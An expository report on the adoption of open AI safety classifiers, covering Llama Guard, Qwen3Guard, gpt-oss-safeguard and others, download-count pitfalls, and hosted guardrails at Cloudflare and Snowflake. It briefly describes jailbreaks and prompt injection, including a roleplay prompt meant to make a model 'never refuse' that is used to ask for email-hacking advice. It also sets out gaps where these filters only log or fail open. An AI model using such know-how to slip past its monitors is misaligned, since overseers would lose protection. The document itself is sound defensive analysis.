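# Who Runs Open Guard Models: The Adoption of Freely Released AI Safety Classifiers

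## What an open guard model is and what counts as adopting one

A guard model is a classifier, often a small language model, that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe under a written policy. It is open if anyone can download and run its weights, whether the licence is permissive or restricted. Meta set the pattern with Llama Guard in December 2023, and Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, OpenAI and several small firms have since released their own guards. The intended users are deployers, the people and organisations that offer an AI system to the public, whether or not they trained the underlying model.

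It is much less clear how many deployers run one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) opens by stating that guard models "now sit on both sides of most production LLM deployments", and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) describes guards as "widely adopted". Neither statement comes with a figure. There seems to be no census of guard use, so the evidence has to come from download counts, product pages, surveys, public code and scans of the internet. What these sources can show depends on how a guard works and what counts as using it.

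### Why put a classifier around a chatbot that already refuses

Most large chatbots have some training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) argues for defence in depth, which means training the model to respond safely and then adding further layers, such as a classifier, to catch what the training misses. For example, Lenin and colleagues describe an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. Users can also write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. In systems that fetch web pages or call other software, the main model also receives text the user didn't write, which may contain planted instructions.

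A chatbot's refusals follow the policy of the company that trained it, and a deployer may want quite different rules. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating in the game and a review site that wants to screen out fake reviews. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no reason to train it to refuse either. Some guards accept a policy prompt, which is the deployer's own rules supplied as text at the time of classification, so they can apply rules that the main model was not trained to follow.

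A guard model can be used as an input filter, which checks what the user sends before the main model answers, or as an output filter, which checks the answer before the user sees it. Meta's notes on Llama Guard 4, reproduced in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, describe the tradeoff. An input filter catches harmful requests before the main model has produced anything, but it also blocks questions that the main model would have handled well. An output filter lets the main model respond first, so if the model sensibly refuses a bad request, the user sees that refusal. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta adds that other people's results may vary.

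Only an output filter could catch the pesticide answer, since the question was fine. But most output filters judge a finished answer, while most chat applications show text as the model produces it, so the application must either hold the answer back or risk showing the harmful part before the filter has checked it. Qwen3Guard's streaming version and HaloGuard 2.0 deal with this by scoring the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

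### One message through Llama Guard 3

Llama Guard 3 is still the easiest guard to follow from end to end. Meta made the 8-billion-parameter version by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, to generate safety verdicts as text.

In *Tutorial*, Hugging Face user LuisVasquezBSC posted an example in which the task is to check an assistant's answer to a harmless message. Someone asks, "I forgot how to kill a process in Linux, can you help?" The assistant answers that the kill command, followed by the process ID, will do it. A crude keyword filter might well flag this exchange because it contains the word "kill".

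The application first fills in a template, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out in full. The template opens with an instruction to check whether the messages of one role, either the user or the agent, contain unsafe content according to the categories below. The hazard taxonomy follows, listing the categories of harm against which the guard judges content. Llama Guard 3 has 13 categories, including S1 (violent crimes), S2 (non-violent crimes) and S13 (elections), based on a list from the industry consortium MLCommons. The 8B version adds S14 for attempts to abuse code interpreters. A deployer can supply just the category names or a full description of each, and can rewrite either.

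That rewriting works because of how Meta trained the first Llama Guard. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning the model on prompts that included a list of categories, which the researchers varied between examples. In some examples they randomly deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct label to "safe". A model trained this way must, at least in principle, follow the list it is given rather than a fixed notion of harm.

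The conversation follows the taxonomy. To check a user's message, the application must leave out any reply to it. If it is checking a reply, as in the Linux example, it includes both messages, because the meaning of a reply such as "sure, here is how" depends on the question. The template ends with an instruction to assess only the last message from the role being checked, giving "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated category codes on the second.

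For the Linux answer, Llama Guard 3 generates the single word "safe". If the assistant had been helping to plan a burglary, the expected output would be "unsafe" with S2 on the line below, because S2 is Meta's category for non-violent crimes, which includes burglary.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, so the output contains more information than that one word. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card therefore recommends using the probability at the first token as a score for "unsafe". The tutorial exists because Llama Guard 3 starts its output with a line break, so the first token is not the verdict. LuisVasquezBSC adds the line breaks to the end of the template so that the verdict comes next, then looks up the probability of "unsafe", whether or not the model would have chosen that word. For the Linux answer, that probability is about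 0.00004.

The deployer then picks a threshold and flags every message that scores above it. A homework helper for children might use a threshold of 0.2, and a tool for crime novelists 0.9. Deployers who skip this step and simply use the word the model generates have in effect set the threshold near 0.5. If they also let the model sample its output randomly, as chatbots commonly do, a message that scores 0.6 will be labeled "unsafe" about 60% of the time and "safe" otherwise.

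Many deployers probably never see the score. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page documents a software wrapper that provides one interface to many different guards. For Llama Guard 3, it returns pass or fail and the category codes but leaves the score field empty. This is convenient, but without the score deployers can't adjust the threshold.

Another part of the application has to act on the guard model's label, and the deployer alone chooses the action. Lenin and colleagues list stopping the answer midway, replacing the rest of it with something safe, or letting it finish and sending it for review. For inputs, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adds logging, escalation and routing the request elsewhere. OpenAI says developers decide "how, if at all" to use the verdict. An application can log a message as "unsafe" and do nothing else, in which case its users would notice no difference from having no guard.

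### Recall, false positives and precision

Three measures describe how well a guard performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Meta reports that Llama Guard 3 8B has a recall of 0.943, a false-positive rate of 0.057 and a precision of 0.952 on English user prompts from Meta's own test set.

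The precision figure needs care, because it depends on how much of the traffic is harmful to begin with. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for the harmful share of all messages:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Meta's three numbers give a *p* of about 0.55, so more than half of the test prompts were harmful. Few live products receive such a high share of harmful messages. Suppose 100 messages in 10,000 are harmful. The same guard at the same threshold catches 94 of them and also flags 564 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision falls to 14 per cent, and about six in seven flagged messages are harmless. Meta warns that the guard might increase refusals of harmless prompts. A deployer might turn the filter on, read a week of complaints and turn it off again, or leave it running without blocking anything.

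Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also loses some recall, and this trade-off varies from guard to guard. A guard can be good at ranking messages from least to most harmful but do less well at any fixed cut-off, which is what deployers have to use. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard called LLaDA-Guard, Qwen3Guard had the best average score on a measure that covers all thresholds. But on two sets of user prompts, it scored below LLaDA-Guard on F1, which combines precision and recall at the cut-off in use.

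### The main open families

The table gives the main families in the order of their release.

| Guard | Maker | Sizes (parameters) | Licence | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 1B, 8B, 11B (with images) | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 community licences | 2024 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma terms | 2024 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (images) | Google | 4B | Gemma terms | March 2025 |
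| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12B | Llama 4 community licence | April 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | 8B | NVIDIA Open Model License, plus Llama 3.1 terms | August 2025 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Apache 2.0 | September 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B, 120B | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | October 2025 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8B | Apache 2.0 | April 2026 |
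| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4B | OpenMDW-1.1, plus Gemma terms | June 2026 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Astroware AI | 0.8B | Open weights | November 2026 |

"Open" covers a range of conditions. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, modify and deploy a model, including commercially, though the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) also applies OpenAI's usage policy to that model. Meta and Google use their own licences and gate the download. Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* requires users to log in to Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, and accept Google's terms; approval is immediate. Mozilla.ai notes a gate on Llama Guard 3 too. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) lists both Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as "permissive" in its comparison of guards, which seems generous. Still, the gates are a small obstacle and probably stop few people who have already decided they want a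 guard.

Size probably matters more, because it determines what hardware the deployer has to pay for. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) object in *Opir* that the usual guards, which have 7 to 22 billion parameters, add one or more full runs of a language model to every exchange they check. They propose a family of encoders, which label a text directly instead of generating a verdict word by word. The smallest have fewer than 100 million parameters. The Qwen and HaloGuard models with under a billion parameters are also a step toward smaller guards. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard works through the deployer's policy in writing before it reaches a verdict, which OpenAI concedes takes time and computing power.

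Developers have also updated their guard families at different rates. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page still offers the three text models built on Gemma 2, and only the image model is built on the later Gemma 3. NVIDIA has released new models much faster. The 8B guard described in NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025) reached Hugging Face in August 2025, the model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026) followed on 16 March 2026, and the one in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) came eleven weeks later. IBM presents Granite Guardian 4.1, which Ollama (2026) dates to April 2026, as a direct replacement for version 3.3. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which tested Qwen3Guard as a detector of planted instructions, dates that model to September 2025. Alibaba has since added a second family, YuFeng-XGuard, which *TRACE*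 (2026) lists among the guards that can work from a user's own risk categories. These updates make users harder to count, since the users of one family may be spread over four or five versions.

### Five stages of adoption

A guard is *available* when a deployer can get it, as downloadable weights or as a hosted service. It is *downloaded* when someone has fetched a copy. It is *integrated* when a product contains code that can call it, *switched on* when that code runs on live traffic, and *enforcing* when the application blocks flagged content or sends it for review. The order is not strict. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page offers Llama Guard 3 as a hosted model, so a customer could enforce its verdicts without downloading anything.

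Some products include a guard model as an opt-in filter, which does nothing until the deployer turns it on. Such a filter reaches only deployers who know about it and care enough to find the setting, which careless deployers are unlikely to do. A default-on filter runs unless the deployer turns it off, so defaults are the most likely way for open guards to reach careless deployers, if they reach them at all.

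Download counts measure adoption only up to the second stage. NVIDIA's page for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety showed 7,444 downloads in the previous month. An automated test that downloads the weights every night can add thirty to the monthly count without protecting anyone, while a company that keeps a copy on its own servers adds one download and may then filter millions of messages. The same page listed 29 Spaces, which are small public apps hosted on Hugging Face, as using the model. This is some evidence of integration, although some of the Spaces may only be demos of the guard.

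Product documentation can show that a guard is available and, if it describes a built-in filter, that a company has integrated it. Good documentation also shows whether the filter is on by default, but almost never how many customers have it on. Cloudflare's page, for example, lists a price per million tokens and has a playground for trying the model, which shows only that Cloudflare is ready to sell the service.

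The main advantage of surveys is that they can cover any stage, including enforcement. But a developer who ticks "we use guardrails" may mean Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service, or just a line in the chatbot's instructions telling it to behave well. Careless deployers are also probably less likely to answer surveys about safety.

An audit of source code is a stricter test of adoption. The auditor can see whether a program calls a guard model and what it does with the guard's output, such as withholding a flagged message. The auditor usually cannot see whether anyone runs the program or with which settings, and cannot inspect private code.

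Network scans query servers exposed to the internet for the models they hold. Finding a guard shows that someone installed it on a running machine, which is better evidence of adoption than a download, but it does not show that any chatbot's messages pass through the guard. Scans also miss every server behind a firewall, so they over-represent careless deployers. This bias is useful for studying whether guards reach those deployers.

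Evidence that a guard is blocking things in live use mostly has to come from whoever deployed it. The security company Sangfor gives such an account in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), but for a guard it built in-house, not an open guard model. Sangfor trained a small general-purpose model, Qwen3-1.7B, on about 200,000 records, most of them made by its own security staff and the rest taken from public safety benchmarks. It put the guard into production on 30 March 2026, monitored the traffic behind it from April to June, and identified six kinds of threat that were getting through.

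### Protection without an open guard

Sangfor's classifier is a substitute filter, meaning protection other than an open guard model. The most common substitutes take far less work. Any deployer whose chatbot runs on a model with safety training already gets that model's refusals. Some companies also run private classifiers around their own models. Lenin and colleagues describe Constitutional Classifiers, which score a frontier model's answer token by token and stop it when the estimated harm crosses a threshold. The weights of these classifiers are not public.

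Hosted moderation services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and the Perspective API, take text from an application and return scores. Inan and colleagues wrote Llama Guard partly in response to these services. They complained that none of them distinguished a user's request from an AI's answer, that each enforced a fixed policy, that deployers could not fine-tune them, and that the underlying models were small. *AprielGuard* repeated most of these complaints two years later. The complaints are fair, but they come from people releasing a rival product and leave out why a small team might not care. OpenAI points out that traditional classifiers of this sort can perform well with low latency and operating cost. Calling a hosted service is also much easier than keeping an 8-billion-parameter model running on a rented graphics processor.

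An application with no open guard in its code may still be well protected, or may have no protection at all. A low count of open guards would be most worrying among deployers who use their own hardware to run a model with weak or deliberately removed refusals, because no provider's filter protects them.

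## Download counts: a small nudity filter and the large text guards

The most downloaded open safety filter is probably a small image classifier that belongs to none of the main guard families. Falcons AI, a company in the United Arab Emirates, publishes it on Hugging Face as Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The classifier labels a picture "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work, here meaning sexually explicit). It is a guard model only in a loose sense, since it has no written policy for a deployer to edit and some of its users, perhaps most, have no AI system to guard. It can screen profile photos on a dating site as easily as the output of an AI image generator.

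### Why the classifier is cheap to run

The classifier is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes tokens. According to Falcons AI's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*, the company fine-tuned a general-purpose image model from Google on about 80,000 pictures of its own, sorted into the two classes. The software shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and the network produces a score for each label in one pass.

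The Falcons AI classifier has 86 million parameters and can run without a graphics card. Llama Guard 3 8B, which generates its verdict as text, has about ninety times as many parameters. In Falcons AI's own evaluation, its classifier handled 52 images a second. At that speed, one machine could check about 4.5 million images a day.

Falcons AI reports 98% accuracy for its nudity classifier. Its reported speed and running time imply a test set of 16,000 images, so the classifier got roughly 314 of them wrong. Falcons AI doesn't report how many of these errors were missed nudity and how many were false alarms. If the error rate were 2% for both explicit and harmless images, and one in a hundred uploaded images were explicit, about two in three flagged images would be harmless.

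### From 66.8 million a month to under 9 million

Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025) ranked the classifier sixth on Hugging Face in February 2025. A year later, it ranked second in *Top 10 most popular LLM models on Hugging Face* (2026), a blog post by Cloudsmith, which sells tools for managing software and models. Its download count then fell steeply. TechForDev's *nsfw_image_detection* page gives a figure from this decline, 35.8 million, and labels it an all-time total. It is almost certainly a monthly figure, because the classifier had nearly twice as many downloads in January 2026 alone.

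| Date | Downloads in the preceding month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | 50.8 million (28 days) | Middle East AI News |
| End of January 2026 | 66.8 million | Cloudsmith |
| 20 April 2026 | 35.8 million | TechForDev |
| 30 May 2026 | 8.69 million | Hugging Face |
| 14 June 2026 | 6.16 million | Falcons AI |
| 23 June 2026 | 8.96 million | Hugging Face |

The last four dates are when the pages were archived, so the counts may be slightly older. The newest count is about 13% of the January figure. Falcons AI had not updated the model since April 2025, so a bad new version can't explain the drop. Meanwhile, the number of "likes" rose from 973 to about 1,110.

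Download counts may be a rough guide to which models matter, but they are a poor measure of how many people use them. The classifier's count fell by nearly 58 million in five months, and it is unlikely that so many users abandoned it. Yet Cloudsmith calls download counts "the most reliable metric for real-world utility" and takes them to represent models in production software. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), which ranked the classifier seventh on the whole site, also assumes that heavily downloaded models are the ones in real use.

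### How Hugging Face counts

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and a large model may split its weights over dozens of them. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts only requests for certain "query files", so that it doesn't count such a model dozens of times. The default query file is config.json, a short file of settings. For Falcons AI's *nsfw_image_detection*, the default rule counts a request for the 724-byte config.json but not one for the 343-megabyte main weights file.

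Hugging Face counts every request for the query file as a download, including HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching its contents. The standard software for loading models normally sends a HEAD request to check whether the copy on disk is up to date. A server that already has the weights can therefore add to the download count each time it starts.

The count also includes repeat downloads by the same user. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures "are not deduplicated by user". For datasets, Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* describes a stricter rule that merges all requests from one internet address within five minutes into a single download. Organisations that publish models can buy anonymised logs that show the type of each request and a scrambled account name or address. Meta could use such logs to estimate how many separate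 parties download Llama Guard, but the public sees only the total.

Automated tests can quickly raise the download count, because many of them run on a blank machine that downloads the model again after every change to the code. Research also adds downloads, because papers that introduce a guard usually compare it with older ones, and a benchmark split into a hundred jobs may download each older guard a hundred times.

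### Two deployers, one classifier

Suppose a small dating site uses the Falcons AI classifier to check 9,000 profile photos in a 30-day month. It rents servers that start when photos arrive and shut down when idle. Each new server requests config.json, which counts as a download, so 150 starts a day produce 4,500 downloads. The site's developers also run automated tests ten times each working day, which adds about 200 downloads and brings the month's total to about 4,700.

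A large photo-sharing company downloads the same classifier once and sets its servers to load it from the company's own storage, without contacting Hugging Face. It checks three million photos a day, or 90 million a month. The company adds one download to the count in the first month and none in the second.

So the dating site has 4,700 times as many downloads and one ten-thousandth of the traffic. The classifier's entire January count could come from about 14,000 sites like it, or from a single company that started a fresh copy for each of some 2.2 million pictures a day. Readers can't distinguish these two cases from the public page.

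The fall in downloads in 2026 seems more likely to have come from a few very heavy users than from thousands of independent deployers, who are unlikely to have dropped a free, unchanged filter within a few months of each other. The heavy users may have stopped using the filter, or they may have begun to keep a local copy, in which case the filter might still be checking as many pictures as before.

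A change or fault in the counter may also explain the fall in the classifier's monthly downloads. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a developer showed that the all-time total for one Qwen model had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million between 8 and 13 June 2026, though a cumulative total should never go down. A Hugging Face employee replied that the team was working on this known issue. Nothing in the thread links the fault to monthly counts, and the classifier's monthly count had already collapsed by the end of May. But the thread also lists several earlier faults that did affect monthly counts.

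### Use that the count misses

Download counts miss some real use. A reply in another forum thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero*, gives two common reasons: the folder may contain no query file, or the user's code may fetch only the weights.

A model's downloads are also split among its copies. Volunteers convert popular models into GGUF, a compact format for running them on personal computers, and publish them under their own accounts. One such copy, tensorblock's *shieldgemma-2b-GGUF*, had 217 monthly downloads in March 2026, none of which count toward Google's original. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file separately, so one person downloading a whole folder adds many downloads to the count. Other users have re-uploaded guards unchanged, including Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, and each re-upload has its own counter.

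Other distributors count downloads separately. As of May 2026, Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, listed 352,300 downloads of ShieldGemma. LM Studio, a similar program, listed 8,200 for *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* as of August. These appear to be totals since release, so they can't simply be added to Hugging Face's monthly figures.

The best evidence that people use the Falcons AI classifier comes from Replicate, a service that hosts models and runs them on request, so customers don't download them. Replicate counts how many times each model is run. Its count for the classifier rose from 62.4 million in July 2025 to 154.8 million in September 2026, an average of about 224,000 runs a day. These runs are stronger evidence of use than downloads because someone was sending pictures through the filter, although some of the runs may have been tests. The counts don't show how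 many customers sent pictures or whether anyone blocked a picture as a result.

### The text guards

Most text guards have much lower counts. The figures below come from pages saved between April and September 2026, because no single day has a figure for every guard. Only Google's *ShieldGemma Release* page gives counts for a whole family on one date, and Google's *shieldgemma-9b* page gives a later count for the middle size. The saved copies of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* pages are almost three months apart. The Llama Guard figure comes from CloudPrice, a price-comparison site, which repeated it from Hugging Face. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian are missing because neither has a dated count.

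The table also includes Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, a small text classifier that looks for jailbreaks and planted instructions. Despite its name, its weights file holds 279 million parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Downloads in the preceding month | Date of page (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcons AI classifier (images) | 86M | 8.96 million | 23 June |
| Prompt Guard 86M | 279M | 4.49 million | 9 September |
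| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 0.6B | 1.33 million | 11 June |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8B | 124,345 | 18 April |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21B | 59,013 | 1 June |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 117B | 5,595 | 24 August |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2B | 9,870 | 15 April |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9B | 797, later 2,318 | 15 April, 8 September |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 27B | 133 | 15 April |

The summer download counts are weaker evidence than those from January 2026 that deployers filter images far more often than text. In June, Qwen's smallest guard had more than a million monthly downloads, while the image classifier had between 6 and 9 million. By September, Prompt Guard had half the classifier's latest count.

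Model size fits the download counts better. Within the ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard families, the smaller model always has the higher count, and the three models with under a billion parameters lead the table. Small models also dominate downloads outside safety. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* found that models with under a billion parameters accounted for 92% of those publishers' downloads. Another small image filter, the safety checker for the image generator Stable Diffusion, helped put its publisher in the top 50. Small models cost less to run, which should attract deployers, but they are also convenient for automated tests, and we can't separate the two effects using download counts. Size also doesn't account for every difference, since Llama Guard 3 8B has over twelve times the downloads of ShieldGemma 2B.

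Changes over time are even harder to interpret. In 5OUNDWAVE5's *llama*, a Hugging Face user's list of models saved in January 2025, Llama Guard 3 8B had 114,000 monthly downloads and Prompt Guard had 9,030. Llama Guard 3 8B's count had barely changed by April 2026, while Prompt Guard's count in September was about 500 times its January 2025 level. Perhaps thousands of developers discovered Prompt Guard, or perhaps one widely used program started loading it by default. Qwen3Guard's history is also unclear. PromptLayer's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B* page listed 3.1 million downloads since release in late June 2026. If that total is right, a large share of nine months' downloads came in the month before 11 June. If it is actually a monthly figure, the monthly count more than doubled in under three weeks.

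Low download counts are more informative than high ones. Each person or company that loads a guard from its original folder in the usual way adds at least one to the count, so the count is an upper limit on how many did so. At most 133 people or companies loaded ShieldGemma 27B from Google's folder this way in the month to mid-April 2026, and some of those were probably researchers. The limit for the Falcons AI classifier is in the millions, which is too high to rule out much. Neither count shows how careful the deployers were. Llama Guard's count also excludes everyone who uses it through a hosting company.

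## Llama Guard inside hosted platforms: Cloudflare, Snowflake and others

A deployer can use Llama Guard without downloading it. Several companies that host AI models or carry web traffic run a guard on their own servers and offer it as a setting. The customer ticks a box or adds a few words to a request, and the platform fills in the template and runs the guard. This is probably the easiest way for a small team to adopt an open guard, but careless deployers benefit only if the platform turns it on by default.

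### One prompt through Cloudflare's AI Gateway

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its AI Gateway forwards requests from an application to the companies whose models it uses, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and logs them. Cloudflare's *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* announced an optional filter for this traffic on 26 February 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, last updated on 27 August 2026, the filter runs Llama Guard 3 8B on Workers AI, the company's model-hosting service.

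Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how the gateway handles one prompt. A user asks OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, "Teach me how to steal company data without being detected". The gateway first runs the prompt through Llama Guard, which labels it unsafe under S2, non-violent crimes. The customer has set S2 to "block", so the gateway returns "Prompt blocked due to security configurations" and never contacts OpenAI, which saves the customer the cost of an answer. If the prompt had passed, the gateway would have forwarded it and then checked the model's answer in the same way. The gateway logs each check with the ID of the original request, so the customer can find them together.

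Customers choose whether to check prompts, answers or both, and set each hazard category to flag, ignore or block. A flagged message goes through, but the log records it. Guardrails covers Llama Guard's categories S1 to S13 but not S14, code interpreter abuse. It adds its own category, P1, for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override the model's instructions. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 86M detects prompt injection.

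Cloudflare's documentation doesn't describe a score threshold, so a customer who gets too many false alarms in one category can't require a higher score before content is blocked, and can only change the category's setting to flag or ignore. A health information site, for instance, might have to stop blocking S6 (specialized advice), which would let dangerous advice through along with ordinary advice.

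The settings also determine what happens when Llama Guard doesn't respond. The gateway blocks the request if the customer has set any category to block, but lets it through unchecked if the customer has only set categories to flag. An outage at Workers AI would therefore take the first customer's chatbot offline, while the second's would keep running unfiltered. This gives deployers who care a lot about uptime a reason to choose flagging, even if they trust Llama Guard's classifications.

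### When "block" only logs

Streaming creates a larger gap. Guardrails still checks and blocks prompts when an application requests a streamed answer, but how it handles the answer depends on which of Cloudflare's two interfaces the application uses. On the gateway's own endpoints, Cloudflare holds back the answer, checks it and delivers it all at once, so the user is protected but loses the word-by-word display. On Cloudflare's general REST API, the user receives the full stream whatever the guard finds, and Cloudflare only logs the result.

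So if a deployer streams answers over the REST API and sets every category to block, the filter can block prompts but not answers. The deployer could easily conclude from the settings screen that answers can be blocked too. Cloudflare plans to add full support for streaming.

Cloudflare lists eight supported languages for Llama Guard, including English, Hindi and Thai but not Chinese or Arabic. For image generators, Guardrails checks the text of the response, including any web address, but doesn't fetch the image. Each evaluation typically adds about half a second, and longer texts take more time because Cloudflare splits them into pieces and checks each one separately.

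### Why Guardrails is opt-in

Guardrails is off until the customer enables it, which Liao says takes "just a few clicks". The customer then pays for the guard's use of Workers AI. LLM Reference's *Using Llama Guard 3 8B on Cloudflare Workers AI* lists the price as $0.48 per million input tokens in October 2026.

Cloudflare does impose some protections on its gateway customers. Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's changelog, records that new gateways have required authentication since 3 November 2026 and that customers can't turn it off. Authentication keeps strangers from sending requests through someone else's gateway. It rarely interferes with legitimate users, while Llama Guard's false alarms would do so far more often.

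Cloudflare is wary of false alarms even when the threat is severe. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* shows that on 18 November 2026 the company released firewall rules against Java4Shell, a newly found software vulnerability, but set them to log by default because they might raise false alarms. If Cloudflare hesitates to block suspected break-ins, it seems unlikely to start blocking conversations by default. Flagging them by default would interrupt nobody, but customers would still pay for the checks and wait for them, and a careless deployer would probably never read the log.

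### The firewall for large customers

Cloudflare also sells a filter that requires no change to the application. The company's web application firewall inspects requests to customers' websites and can block those that look like attacks. An add-on called Firewall for AI, since renamed AI Security for Apps, does the same for prompts. Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* how Cloudflare built Llama Guard 3 into the beta version of the product.

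Cloudflare sends each prompt to several detectors in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest. One detector looks for personal data such as card numbers, while Llama Guard looks for unsafe topics. Cloudflare gives each analysis two seconds, after which the firewall proceeds with whatever results it has, even if Llama Guard's verdict is missing.

The detectors only label requests, and the customer has to write rules to act on those labels. In Radwan and Deschamps's two examples, one rule logs any prompt in S10 (hate) or S12 (sexual content), and the other blocks every prompt that Llama Guard labels unsafe. A customer who turns on the add-on but writes no rules can see detections on a dashboard, but the add-on doesn't block any prompts.

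The firewall also filters only input. Radwan and Deschamps planned to add checks on answers, but Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, updated on 24 August 2026, still describes only scans of incoming requests.

Small deployers can't buy this filter. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) announced its release to Enterprise customers on 11 March 2026 and said it would come to all plans "soon". By late August, the detections were still a paid Enterprise add-on that customers had to arrange through their account team. Free, Pro and Business plans included only endpoint discovery, which lists the parts of a website that use a language model. To protect those endpoints, a small company has to use something else, such as Guardrails, which requires it to route its model requests through AI Gateway.

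### A rule that stopped matching

In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* listed the firewall's default topics as Llama Guard's S1 to S14. Customers could add up to 20 topics of their own, such as "seeking financial advice", which a different classifier scored. Then, between 6 and 12 October, Cloudflare's *Changelog* announced a new set of default categories. Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories* gives six:

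- violence and weapons
- non-violent crime
- sexual content
- child safety
- hate and discrimination
- self-harm and suicide

Elections, defamation and privacy no longer have categories of their own.

Cloudflare warned that customers' rules would remain valid but would stop matching categories it had removed or renamed. The first sample rule from Radwan and Deschamps, which checks for S10 and S12, now matches nothing. A customer who had copied it and missed the notice would have lost that logging without seeing an error. The second sample rule should still work because it doesn't specify any category.

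It's unclear whether Llama Guard still runs behind the new categories, because the changelog doesn't name the model. Deployers can rewrite Llama Guard's taxonomy, so a new list doesn't prove that Cloudflare changed models. But Cloudflare had an alternative by then. On 1 October, it released two open models of its own for fast classification, also hosted on Workers AI (*Introducing Clef*, 2026).

The October changes also let customers write rules for prompts that a detector failed to check. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reports intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection on 27 October. Customers with a rule for failed checks could have blocked the affected prompts, but those who relied only on a rule against unsafe topics probably let some through.

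### Snowflake's two sets of guardrails

Snowflake stores and analyses data for companies, and its customers can run language models next to that data. It made a filter called Cortex Guard generally available on 24 July 2024 (Snowflake, 2024). Customers call a model through a function named COMPLETE and turn on the filter by adding "guardrails: true" to the call. The setting covers only that request, so any call written without it goes unfiltered.

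Cortex Guard checks only the model's answers. In Snowflake's example, a user prompts Mistral 7B, a small open model, to play a customer service agent who never refuses a request, and asks how to hack into a coworker's email. The model writes an answer, Llama Guard 2 classifies it as harmful, and the application receives "Response filtered by Cortex Guard" instead. The usage record shows 86 tokens for the prompt, 503 for the blocked answer and 651 for the guard, more than doubling the total.

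Snowflake's Cortex Guard launched with Llama Guard 2, though Snowflake may have replaced it since. Llama Guard 2 covered 11 categories and lacked the defamation and elections categories that Llama Guard 3 has. Snowflake recommended that every enterprise enable Cortex Guard in production, but didn't turn it on by default.

Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails* describes a separate, newer feature that looks for prompt injections in the text that Snowflake's AI agents get back from documents and other software. A company might want both features, since Cortex Guard is meant to keep harmful answers from reaching users and the newer guardrails are meant to stop documents from hijacking agents. Snowflake doesn't name an open guard model behind the newer feature.

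Cortex AI Guardrails are also opt-in, but an administrator enables them once for the whole account, which is harder to forget than a setting on every call. The administrator can choose BLOCK or LOG, and Snowflake charges by the number of tokens scanned in either mode. In BLOCK mode, when the guardrails detect an injection, the model gets a warning about the flagged text so that it can ignore the instructions. Whether the attack fails depends partly on how well the model follows the warning.

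### Couchbase, Red Hat and Groq

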